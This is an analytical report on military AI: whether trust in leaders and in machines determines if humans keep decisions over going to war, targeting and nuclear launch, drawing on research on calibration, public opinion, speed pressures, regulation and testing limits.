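# Trust in leaders and in technology, and whether humans keep the decision to use force

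## Which decisions are at stake, and what it means to trust a person or a machine

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that does mental work people would otherwise do, to sort intelligence, warn of attacks, find possible targets and steer weapons. Governments that field such systems usually promise that humans will keep the decision to use force. Whether that promise holds depends on law, engineering and trust. A commander who trusts a machine too much may stop checking its output and sign orders without judging whether to use force. Trust among people matters too, because citizens have to take a government's word about what happens inside a secret command post, and governments have to guess how much their rivals have handed over to machines.

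### Going to war, choosing targets, launching nuclear weapons

"The decision to use force" covers several decisions, which different people make. Political leaders decide whether to go to war, though the United Nations Charter prohibits the resort to force, with a few exceptions. Once a war has begun, officers and soldiers, who are bound by international humanitarian law, decide whom and what to attack, perhaps hundreds of times a day. Launching nuclear weapons may also start a war, but it belongs in its own category because very few people make that decision (in the United States, only the president has the authority) and nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

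Most public argument about military AI concerns the choice of targets, but Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, ask for more attention to a government's earlier decision about whether to fight at all. They see two ways AI could enter this decision. The first is automated self-defence, where a government gives a machine standing permission to respond to an attack, and the response begins the war. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, whose work they summarise, imagines a clash between autonomous underwater vehicles that grows into a war partly because a machine cannot interpret a warning shot. The second way is through decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or actions for a human to accept or reject. A leader still decides whether to fight, but has machine predictions to consider.

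Erskine and Miller call the more direct use of AI in deliberations about going to war "imminent and inevitable", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They cite AI's spread elsewhere, governments' fear of falling behind, and deals such as the one in November 2024 that made the AI company Anthropic's Claude models available to American defence and intelligence agencies through the data firm Palantir. These are decent reasons to expect such use, but they acknowledge that their forecast is speculative. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, knew of no decision-support system that governments used directly in deciding whether to go to war. AI influenced those decisions only through the collection and analysis of intelligence.

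Assaad and Williams describe an imaginary system to show what a direct role might look like. Networks of sensors watch for missile launches, weapons fire and heavier traffic on strategic routes, and models trained to recognize normal peacetime activity flag departures from it. Other models search intelligence data, press reports and transcripts for anything unusual. The results form a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to another set of models that suggest how to use force. The leader doesn't have to follow the suggestions and also hears from human advisers, but by then much of what the leader believes about the danger has passed through software that neither the leader nor the advisers built.

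In Erskine's collection of policy briefs, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI might help leaders in a nuclear crisis see that an adversary is acting out of fear, by finding patterns that analysts overlook. They also warn that relying on AI too heavily could displace the direct contact between leaders that ends crises.

Hardly any government seems to want a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. The United States pledged in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that nuclear use should remain under human control. Erskine and Miller worry more about the warnings and assessments that reach the leader who decides. In the best-known precedent, in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming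 American missiles was false. Assaad and Williams draw on this case for their imaginary system. Petrov had no power to launch anything, but if he had reported the attack as real, the machine's error would have reached people who did. AI can also change a leader's reasons for launching. If better sensors let one side track the other's submarines or mobile launchers, the weaker side may fear losing its weapons and be tempted to fire early.

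### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military automation describe the human role by its place in a "loop" that runs from sensing to action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person is involved. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, so humans are either on the loop or out of it.

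Missile defence is the usual example of a human on the loop. Balis and O'Neill (2022) explain in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, that incoming missiles leave too little time for even an experienced crew to respond, so the system detects and fires while the crew watches. After the American Patriot system shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, the military put people back into part of the decision, but a Patriot still shot down another friendly aircraft. Cyber defence often leaves people out of the loop altogether, again because of speed.

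The Patriot record is a warning against reading too much into the labels. A person can sit in the loop with a few seconds, an unfamiliar screen and no independent information. For this reason many governments and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control": control by a person who understands the system, has time to judge, can stop it and answers for the result. A supervisor who has only the stop button meets one of those conditions. (United States policy uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".)

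Balis and O'Neill doubt that meaningful human control can achieve what people want from it. If algorithms determine what a commander sees and what is left out, the commander's control is already partial before there is any choice to make. They would instead rebuild headquarters, training and careers around teams of people and machines. Their paper aims to help armed forces adopt AI, and the defence company QinetiQ shares the imprint. Their objection is still a good one, but it also gives a commander who cannot tell what the software left out at least as much reason to use it less as to reorganise around it, which they do not conclude.

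### How a decision passes to a machine

In a formal transfer, a choice about force passes from a person to a machine by rule. A navy makes one when it sets a ship's defences to fire automatically at incoming missiles. An inquiry could find both the person who wrote the rule and the person who switched the system to that mode.

The decision can also pass to a machine without any change of rule, in a de facto transfer, when the person responsible stops exercising judgment. Suppose an officer must approve every target that a decision-support system recommends, but the recommendations arrive faster than anyone could examine them, so the officer approves each one after a glance. The officer is still formally in the loop. Assaad and Williams describe Lavender, a system that the Israeli military has used since 2023 to identify targets in Gaza, as working with "minimal human oversight". Erskine and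 Miller fear that a president could likewise remain formally in charge of nuclear weapons while in practice endorsing machine outputs that no one present can understand or audit.

One way to tell whether a decision has passed from a person to a machine is to ask what the person would have done if the machine had been wrong. An officer who approves a hundred sound recommendations may have judged each one, but if the same officer would have approved a hundred bad ones as readily, the machine made the decision. This is hard to establish from outside because the officer's signature looks the same in both cases, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent officers from approving recommendations this way. Balis and O'Neill go further and ask whether a human decision to kill, based on data that algorithms mined, sifted and interpreted, really involves more human agency than one a machine carries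 out from start to finish. The human decision can involve more agency if the person has the means to disagree with the machine.

Formally transferring decisions to machines has its own drawback. In the briefs that Erskine collected, Deeks suggests that an adversary may forgive a human's error more readily than a machine's, and concludes that states should hesitate to replace people with systems that are no more accurate.

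### What it is to trust someone

Most researchers start from a definition that comes from the study of workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. A prediction about what another party will do therefore counts as trust only when one has something to lose.

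Mayer and colleagues trace the trustworthiness that people see in one another to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means competence in a particular field, so a brilliant pilot may be a poor judge of a diplomatic crisis. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit to yourself. Integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether someone's words match their deeds. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. A voter might think a president is able and keeps to his or her own principles, but doubt that the president cares what happens to conscripts. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, which Mayer and colleagues treat as a stable trait.

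They insist that predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes anyone who brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves. Cooperation doesn't prove trust either, since people cooperate with those they distrust when someone will punish cheating. For example, two hostile governments may keep an arms agreement because each expects to catch the other's violations.

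The most influential philosophical account of how trust differs from mere reliance is Annette Baier's, from 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, Baier held that we are disappointed when someone we merely rely on fails us, whereas trust exposes us to betrayal. If an alarm clock we rely on breaks, we may be annoyed, but the clock has not betrayed us. Later writers often shorten Baier's view to "only trust can be betrayed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that her own wording was milder, since she wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down".

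Baier explained the difference between trust and reliance by goodwill. When we trust people, we count on them to act out of goodwill towards us, rather than habit or self-interest, and so we feel betrayed if they let us down. Critics object that we seem to trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well, and that a confidence trickster counts on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Russell Hardin based trust on self-interest instead: I can trust you when you want our relationship to last and so treat my interests as part of your own. His account fits dealings between states rather well. Critics reply that it describes someone reliable, whom we should still watch.

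No definition of trust settles all this, but a report on the use of force needs one that covers both presidents and missiles. Here, trust means accepting vulnerability to a person, institution or machine because one expects it to act or perform as it should. Reliance means acting on what a person or machine provides, whether or not one trusts it.

In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. The distinction matters because other factors also affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, and a soldier may distrust one but use it because of an order or because nothing else works. A survey that asks officers whether they trust AI therefore measures their attitude, and a log of the recommendations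 they accepted measures their reliance, but neither shows whether the system was trustworthy.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust applies to a party whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition". By that standard, and by Baier's, people can rely on a targeting program, as they do on an alarm clock, but they can't trust it. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist whom Balis and O'Neill cite, argues that nobody should need to trust AI, since engineers can build it for accountability and people can answer for its failures.

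Roff and Danks begin *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* with the kinds of trust soldiers need. Soldiers have what the paper calls thin trust in their equipment. They know what a rifle or a vehicle will do in conditions they have trained for, and the reasons for its behavior are purely mechanical. They need thick trust in one another because battle produces situations that no training covered. In those situations, they have to understand why a comrade acts, and know the comrade's beliefs and aims well enough to guess what the comrade will do next.

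Neither kind of trust suits the autonomous weapons Roff and Danks have in mind. Thin trust would fail because such a weapon would respond to changing situations and make plans beyond its immediate task, so it could do new things even in familiar conditions. The weapon would also have no human reasons for a soldier to understand, which thick trust requires. They conclude that more autonomy brings less trust, at least for weapons of the near future. They suggest a specialist handler for each system, like the handler of a military dog, joint training from boot camp onwards, and a way of buying weapons that ensures everyone understands them.

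The argument is persuasive about what soldiers would have grounds to trust, but much weaker as a forecast of what they will do, because people often rely on machines they do not understand. Experimenters use the term "automation bias" for following a machine's wrong advice when the error could have been noticed. The argument also applies to fewer systems than the word "autonomous" suggests. Soldiers could plausibly place thin trust in a missile-defence battery that follows fixed rules against a narrow class of targets, even though it acts quickly.

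Balis and O'Neill take the looser view that trusting a machine requires only positive expectations of its performance, even if it has no motives. They argue that part of what looks like trust in a machine is trust in the people behind it. When the French army introduced machines for packing parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence. Their confidence returned after the army insisted that the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute picked at random from those the machine had packed. The supervisor was accepting the same vulnerability as the soldiers and, unlike the machine, was capable of betraying them. Balis and O'Neill expect this kind of trust to weaken as systems spread to units that have never met a developer.

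It seems fair to speak of trusting a machine if "trust" means an expectation about how it will perform. Only one of Mayer and colleagues' three grounds for trust, ability, applies to machines. Questions about benevolence and integrity, and any charge of betrayal, apply to the people who built the system, bought it and sent it into battle.

McFarland (2022) observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems* that states discussing regulation talk about human control and almost never about relying on trust in the system. Balis and O'Neill explain that control is often seen as the opposite of trust, since nobody supervises what they trust completely. In practice a commander needs some of both, and the balance should depend on how good the machine is.

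### When trust fits the machine

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a malfunctioning automatic navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. In a wartime example from *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025), the Japanese navy trusted its ciphers enough in 1943 to transmit the full escort itinerary for Admiral Yamamoto's flight. The Americans decrypted the message and shot down his aircraft.

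To illustrate what calibration requires of an operator, suppose a decision-support system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are sound and 100 are wrong. Three operators handle these recommendations differently.

| Operator | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 90 | 90 |
| Catches half the errors, rejects 5% of the right advice | 50 | 45 |

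The operator in the middle row knows the system's accuracy exactly but is of little use, because an average does not show which recommendations are bad. Lee and See ask for trust that is specific as well as correct overall, meaning that it changes with the system's particular function or mode. Developing such trust takes time, since 1,000 checks at five minutes each take more than 83 hours. It also takes separate information, and meaningful human control requires both.

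The operator in the bottom row halves the number of wrong recommendations that go through, but total mistakes fall only from 100 to 95, because 45 of the operator's 95 rejections are wrong. Whether the checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It is plainly worthwhile if a wrong acceptance kills a family and a wrong rejection lets a truck escape. It may not be in a missile defence, where rejecting a true warning may sink the ship.

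Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the system's accuracy. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, c the share of errors the operator catches, and f the share of right recommendations the operator wrongly rejects. Ignoring the time it takes, checking is worthwhile when a wrong acceptance does more than pf / ((1 − p)c) times as much harm as a wrong rejection. For the operator above, that figure is 0.9. With a system that is right 99% of the time, it rises to 9.9, because errors are rare and the same operator rejects about ten good recommendations for each bad one caught. At 70%, it drops to about 0.23. An operator who is equally suspicious of every system will therefore trust most of them too much or too little.

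All of this assumes that somebody knows p. Balis and O'Neill cite a report on an American air force targeting system that seemed to succeed 90% of the time but really succeeded about 25% of the time. They add that armed forces learn a system's real success rate more slowly than a trading firm, which sees the results of its algorithms constantly, because contact with an enemy is sporadic and many other factors affect the outcome of a decision. For decisions to go to war, this problem may be impossible to solve. Müller and colleagues note that users of a cipher can find out that it failed, because the enemy reads the message and acts on it. But nobody can rerun history to learn whether a pre-emptive strike advised by a machine was necessary, so a leader could consult such a system for a whole career without gaining the experience needed to calibrate their trust in it.

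### Who trusts whom

Soldiers and their machines are one pair among several. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) also names the public, which has to trust its armed forces, and allies, who need confidence in what the others are developing. Müller and colleagues draw attention to the developers who build a system and the integrators who fit it into a headquarters, two groups on whom every user depends and whom few users meet. The relationships that matter most for who decides on force are these:

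- The public and its leaders. Citizens accept that a few people may start or widen a war in their name, often on secret information.
- Leaders and officers. Leaders depend on officers to report honestly what a system can do, and officers depend on leaders for lawful orders.
- Soldiers and machines. Soldiers stake their own lives and other people's on a system's output, and the trust runs one way.
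- Rival governments. Each is exposed to the other's weapons and must judge, with little access, whether people still control them.

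## The argument that trust settles who decides

Who trusts whom matters for the use of force only if trust affects who ends up deciding. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. People hand a decision to whichever they trust more, the leader or the machine.
2. The people whose trust is in question can influence that choice.
3. What they trust depends on claims they can assess.
4. Speed and competition do not override the choice.

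If all of these premises are true, humans will keep decisions over force only if people trust the right things and distrust the wrong ones. Anyone who wants humans to keep deciding could then work on trust, for example by exposing false claims about machines or voting out dishonest leaders. But the premises can fail. If people can't assess the claims they hear, trust may still determine who decides, but people will trust whatever is sold to them most skillfully. If the need for speed forces the choice, what people trust will hardly matter.

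### Choosing between a leader and a machine

Distrust of people gives some rulers a reason to automate. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, point out that totalitarian governments fear their own armies, which may one day challenge them. Autonomous weapons would let such a government depend on fewer soldiers and control operations more tightly from the centre. A ruler could want them to reduce the risk of a coup, even without believing that they choose targets better than officers do. Hill and Gerras expect America's potential adversaries to have this motive, but they infer it from the nature of those governments and give no example of a ruler who acted on it.

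However, a leader and a machine are rarely considered for the same task. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether the vehicle under a tarpaulin is a rocket launcher. Judgment means deciding how much each outcome matters, such as whether destroying the launcher justifies endangering the family next door. An officer may trust software more than any colleague to make the prediction and still want a human to make the judgment. So the premise has to apply to each part of a decision separately.

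People also hand over decisions for reasons other than trust, as missile-defence crews do when they lack time. In a de facto transfer, nobody compares the leader with the machine, because the officer stops judging without ever concluding that the software is better at it. The premise therefore fits formal transfers, where someone can weigh the alternatives, much better than de facto ones.

### Trust in both, in one or in neither

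Asking whom people trust more leaves out how much they trust either. Citizens who rate leaders and machines equally might trust both or neither, and they would want quite different things. Taken with the level of trust, the premises suggest these outcomes:

| | High trust in machines | Low trust in machines |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust in leaders** | Leaders automate as much as they like | Leaders decide, and machines at most advise |
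| **Low trust in leaders** | Pressure to replace human judgment | Demand for outside limits on both |

Humans seem most likely to keep the decision to use force where people trust leaders and distrust machines. But a popular leader there who dismisses a machine's correct warning will face few questions about it.

People have the strongest motive to replace human judgment when they trust machines and distrust their leaders. But the public can rarely act on this motive, because the leader it distrusts would have to give up the decision. A ruler who distrusts the officers below can simply take decisions away from them, so automation is more likely to take decisions from subordinates than from the person at the top. Concentrating decisions at the top also becomes more attractive, according to Goldfarb and Lindsay, if a commander can state in advance exactly when to act, because machines can then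 apply that one judgment to a great many situations.

Where people trust both leaders and technology, their trust in leaders protects human decisions only as long as the leaders want humans to keep making them. People who think a president wise have less reason to want a machine to replace the president's judgment, but their trust also gives the president more freedom to automate. Suppose the president wants a navy's defences to fire on aircraft without human approval, as they already do on missiles. Citizens who trust the president may not demand to see the tests that distrustful citizens would insist on seeing.

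The political scientist Sarah Maxey finds a comparable pattern outside AI, in the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The public deferred to the executive early on, which allowed lasting institutional changes. Maxey sees the challenge for American democracy more in how elites misuse or bypass public consent than in public opinion itself.

People who trust neither leaders nor machines have reason to constrain both with laws and inspections. If no institution is strong enough to enforce these, whoever already controls the weapons will decide whether to use them, regardless of whom people trust.

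### How far opinion moves the people who decide

Public trust matters only if the people who make decisions about force care what the public thinks. Several experiments suggest that they do. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) presented current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, with a hypothetical crisis. Ten armed terrorists had come out of a tunnel near the Lebanese border and wounded several soldiers, and some of them had escaped. The government was considering an attack on their bases in Lebanon, and the security establishment was divided. Each respondent read, at random, that more than 75% of voters either wanted the attack or opposed it. Support for attacking was 16 percentage points higher among those who read that voters wanted it.

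The respondents had been close to real decisions of this kind, and 43% had served as ministers or deputy ministers, according to the study's supplementary information. But only 87 of the 288 people the researchers contacted took part, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

Public opinion seems to affect military officers about as much as it affects elected leaders, even though officers don't have to win elections. Lin-Greenberg's *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises* (2021) found that American officers' support for an operation in Somalia was 15 points higher when the public favoured it than when the public opposed it.

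Nuclear weapons are a harder test because advisers have many other things to consider. Herzog, Smetana and two colleagues asked American and British government employees and British members of parliament to imagine advising their president or prime minister. In the scenario, Iran had attacked their country's bases with missiles and nerve agents, killing thousands of troops and civilians. Some respondents read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81% opposed it. The table shows the share who said they were likely to advise a nuclear strike.

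| Respondents | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

The result for the 103 members of parliament narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect of public support was also smaller when the scenario was a reply to a North Korean nuclear attack, at 9 to 11 points, and was statistically significant only among British government employees. An anti-nuclear campaigner criticized the study, and Herzog replied in *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading*.

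These experiments are decent evidence that public opinion affects whether leaders and officers want to use force. They provide little evidence about whether it affects who or what makes the decision, since none of them included questions about machines. Voters also have influence through elections. When Tomz and colleagues had Israelis and Americans choose between invented parties or candidates, security policy affected their choices as much as economic or religious policy did. But the approval settings on a targeting program may never come up in a campaign.

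Military leaders also influence public opinion. *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports a survey of 5,500 Americans. Hearing that senior officers opposed an intervention reduced public support for it by 7 points, while hearing that they backed it raised support by 3. Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, reported effects of this kind from nearly 12,000 interviews. Generals who want a new system can therefore help create the public support that later seems to authorise it, though shifts this small can produce a majority only if support is already close to one.

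Public influence does not always favour restraint either. In the Iranian scenario, advisers were more willing to recommend a nuclear strike when the public wanted one. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, notes that surveys find public support for nuclear use alarmingly high and easy to change, and that most people know little about the subject and seldom think about it. If so, restraint may depend on elites who can resist the public. The premise that public opinion has influence could therefore be true without making human control any safer.

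### Whether people can assess what they hear

People do respond to claims about what a weapon will do. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, showed 1,046 American adults descriptions of military strikes that varied at random in expected civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon. Expected civilian deaths affected support for the strikes most, and effectiveness also mattered.

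The type of weapon also mattered when deaths and effectiveness were the same. Respondents liked cyberattacks best, then conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a weapon they liked to a more effective or less deadly strike with one they disliked. AI was not among the categories, but if people judge it the same way, a government could win support by calling a system "decision support" instead of "autonomous", without changing how it works.

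Respondents in the experiment also got their casualty figures from the researchers, whereas citizens get them from people who may have an interest in promoting the technology. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that most policymakers and outside observers find it hard to evaluate claims about military AI, and that armed services and contractors have reasons to exaggerate what it can do.

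Lindsay's main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on its software, argued that nobody could test the system realistically before a war, because it had to tell missiles from decoys whose characteristics the designers wouldn't know until the day of battle. He also wrote that some people privately told him the software could not be built, but wanted the programme to continue because it might pay for good research. Citizens who trusted the programme would therefore have been trusting experts who did not believe the software could be built.

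Parnas's resignation also suggests how people without technical knowledge can do better than guess. They can't check the software, but they can notice that an expert gave up a position to criticise it. Likewise, the French parachutists in Balis and O'Neill's example didn't need to understand the packing machine to trust it once its supervisor had to jump. The premise is believable if it means that people can sometimes assess who is vouching for a system and what that person has at stake, but not if it means that they can assess the system itself.

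### Whether speed leaves anyone a choice

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras argue that in fast, intense wars the American commitment to a human in the loop will at best preserve an illusion of control. The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women can't wrap chocolates as fast as a conveyor belt delivers them, so they eat some and hide others in their clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

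Hill and Gerras expect much the same of officers. More sensors, more autonomous systems and denser networks will produce more decisions and leave less time for each, so decisions will pile up for the people who must approve them. Those people will improvise, perhaps by bundling many recommendations into one approval, accepting recommendations without scrutiny, or changing the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions need their approval. Each of these would, in practice, transfer decisions from the officers to the system. An army that refuses to accept this may lose to one that does. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

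Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that this worry came up at a hearing in Washington in September.

Hill and Gerras cite Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, as evidence from a real war, but it is poor evidence that speed left officers no alternative to giving up their judgment. One intelligence officer said that there were always another 36,000 targets waiting, and a second described spending 20 seconds on each. At that rate, 36,000 targets take 200 hours. At five minutes each they take 3,000 hours, which 25 officers working 12-hour days could finish in ten days. Some targets would have moved in the meantime, but the officers were not racing an incoming missile. Commanders could have assigned more reviewers or bombed fewer people. Lavender does show how readily officers give up judgment when their superiors want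 volume.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make human judgment more important. They argue that organisations will need more judgment as machines make prediction easier, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. How far machines can replace people depends on the data and on how hard the judgment is. Machines do well alone when data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, while people have the advantage when data are sparse and goals are contested, as in strategy and command. Clear goals with poor data are dangerous, because a machine will pursue its goal even when its predictions are poor and may fire on the wrong people. Where data are plentiful but the judgment is difficult, as in much intelligence work, people can use machine predictions if they audit them carefully.

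They add that an enemy facing good predictions will try to change the problem, for instance by corrupting the data or attacking in a way that earlier data doesn't cover. Lindsay points out that machine learning works best when the thing it has learned about changes slowly, so if AI did speed up war, it would undermine one of the conditions for its own success.

Part of this case is out of date, because Goldfarb and Lindsay treated AI as a tool for prediction, and AI systems now also plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. Software that proposes how to use force, like the system Assaad and Williams imagine, is already built to rank some outcomes above others. But somebody had to supply that ranking, and better predictions don't determine how many civilian deaths an army should accept for a bridge.

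The two forecasts can also be reconciled, because Goldfarb and Lindsay describe what armies need to fight well, whereas Hill and Gerras describe what overloaded people will probably do. Judgment could become both more valuable and rarer. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) fear roughly this in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. Commanders develop judgment by practising it, so officers who defer to software for years may lose the ability to overrule it. Political choices also become part of the system's design, where commanders no longer see them as choices.

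The need for speed does override trust in missile defence and some cyber defence. It puts pressure on people but leaves them a choice when target lists take weeks to work through, and in most decisions to go to war. Competition may push states towards automation even when time pressure does not.

### Distrust as a safeguard

Democracies normally protect their citizens through checks on officials rather than trust in them. James Madison defended the separation of powers in the American constitution on the assumption that officials would be ambitious and need others to check them. By the same reasoning, laws, legislatures and inspectors should be better than trust at keeping the decision to use force with humans, because they can work even when the leader is dishonest and the public knows nothing about software.

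One such safeguard is to spread a decision among several people. When Israel changed its law on who may declare war, the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv argued in *Who Will Make the Decision?* that at least the entire Security Cabinet should take part in a decision for war, although smaller groups could settle tactics.

Another approach is to regulate the machines. In June 2026 the US Senate's Armed Services Committee approved draft rules for autonomous weapons and military AI (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and a central repository would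 collect records of failures and near misses. The draft forbids using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. It also includes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly intended to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026).

None of these rules requires a senator to trust a president, a general or a manufacturer, but they work only if senators use them. A record of the machine's logic, for example, is of little use if nobody asks for it. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

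The draft also shows how weak such safeguards can be. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the administration had proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds. The June text is also not law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published a version on 8 December that negotiators had drawn from the Senate and House bills. If officers kept approving recommendations at a glance, the rules would at least create a record that they spent 20 seconds on each target.

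Institutions built on distrust still need some trust. Inspectors have to believe that the records are complete, and soldiers have to believe that someone will back them if they refuse an unlawful order. Oberfield (2026), in *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, found that a pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made American service members more willing to disobey such orders, while one from military leaders had no effect. The law was the same in both cases, but soldiers' willingness to uphold it depended partly on who spoke up for it. A government that replaced those soldiers with machines would also remove the people who might refuse. Institutions can narrow the trust they need by relying on things that are easier to check, such as a testing office's independence rather than a president's wisdom.

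### What would show that trust matters

If trust in the right things is necessary for human control, then humans lose the decision to use force whenever that trust is missing. One good counterexample would refute this claim, such as a country whose citizens distrust their leaders and overrate machines, but whose laws and inspectors ensure that officers still judge each attack. To confirm such a case, researchers would have to check what the officers do as well as what the rules require.

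Missile defence counts against the claim that humans will keep the decision to use force whenever people trust the right things. A crew could know exactly how reliable its system was in every situation and still have no time to judge each shot.

The most modest possibility is that a change in trust alters who decides even when speed, law and competition stay the same. Researchers could test this in soldiers by giving similar groups of officers the same system and rules, telling each group something different about how reliable the system is, and counting how many wrong recommendations each group stops. They would then vary how long the officers have to decide. If officers stop most of the errors when they have five minutes and almost none when they have 20 seconds, whatever they have heard about the system, time matters more than trust.

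The public's trust is harder to study because it affects decisions slowly and through other people, but researchers could adapt the Knesset experiment. They would tell some legislators that 75% of voters want a human to examine every target, and tell others that 75% would leave this to the machine. They would then ask both groups whether they would vote for a law requiring a human to examine every target.

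## Promises that the technology is safe, and what tests can show

Officers and voters mostly learn how reliable a system is from a manufacturer, general or minister who promises that it is safe. Calling a system "safe" commits that person to very little. A promise that outsiders could check would give an error rate, the conditions in which that rate holds, and a way to stop the system when it goes wrong.

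Suppose a navy promises that its missile defence will fire on a friendly aircraft less than once in 10,000 approaches, in ordinary coastal traffic without jamming, and that the watch officer can abort an interceptor for ten seconds after launch. To justify the error rate, the navy needs a count of failures in trials and an argument that the trial conditions resembled those where its ships will sail. It needs to test the abort button separately, with an officer who doesn't know that an error is coming, because even a working button is useless if the officer takes twelve seconds to notice the mistake. Governments have a motive to publicise the error rate and leave out the rest, because expected deaths strongly affect public support.

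### How many clean trials it takes

A quick statistical estimate called the rule of three shows how much a run of successful tests can prove. If a system completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A system that completes a hundred trials without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of about 3%.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05, so that a clean run has a 5% chance, and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

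| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The navy in the example would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take more than eight years at ten a day. If the system failed once, the navy would need about 47,000 trials.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the navy flies the same aircraft along the same path 30,000 times, it learns little about how the aircraft performs on other paths. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever the manufacturer updates the software, because the navy has not tested the new version.

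Engineers can often get by with far fewer trials because they understand how a thing works. David Parnas, the critic of Reagan's missile shield, explained why this is harder with software. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, pointed out that continuous mathematics describes most traditional machines, so a small change in the input produces a correspondingly small change in the output. An engineer who has tested a bridge with loads of 10 and 20 tonnes has good reason to expect no surprise at 15. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and a program that handles one case correctly may fail on its neighbour. (Neural networks are usually continuous in the strict mathematical sense, but this is little comfort, since changes to an image that a person can't see may change what the network recognises in it.)

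### Why war cannot supply the trials

An air force can fly 300 drones of a known type at a defensive battery on a test range and learn a lot about how the battery handles that type. In war, the enemy studies the battery and sends something else. Assaad and Williams argue that it may be impossible to realistically test AI for decisions about going to war until leaders have made those decisions and lived with the consequences. The system they imagine learns from peacetime data, but leaders would need it most when an adversary stops behaving as it does in peacetime.

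They also describe a problem with timing. Sensor readings, press reports and intelligence arrive with different delays, so the software may combine information from different moments into a picture that was never true. A test on a fast, undamaged network could miss this.

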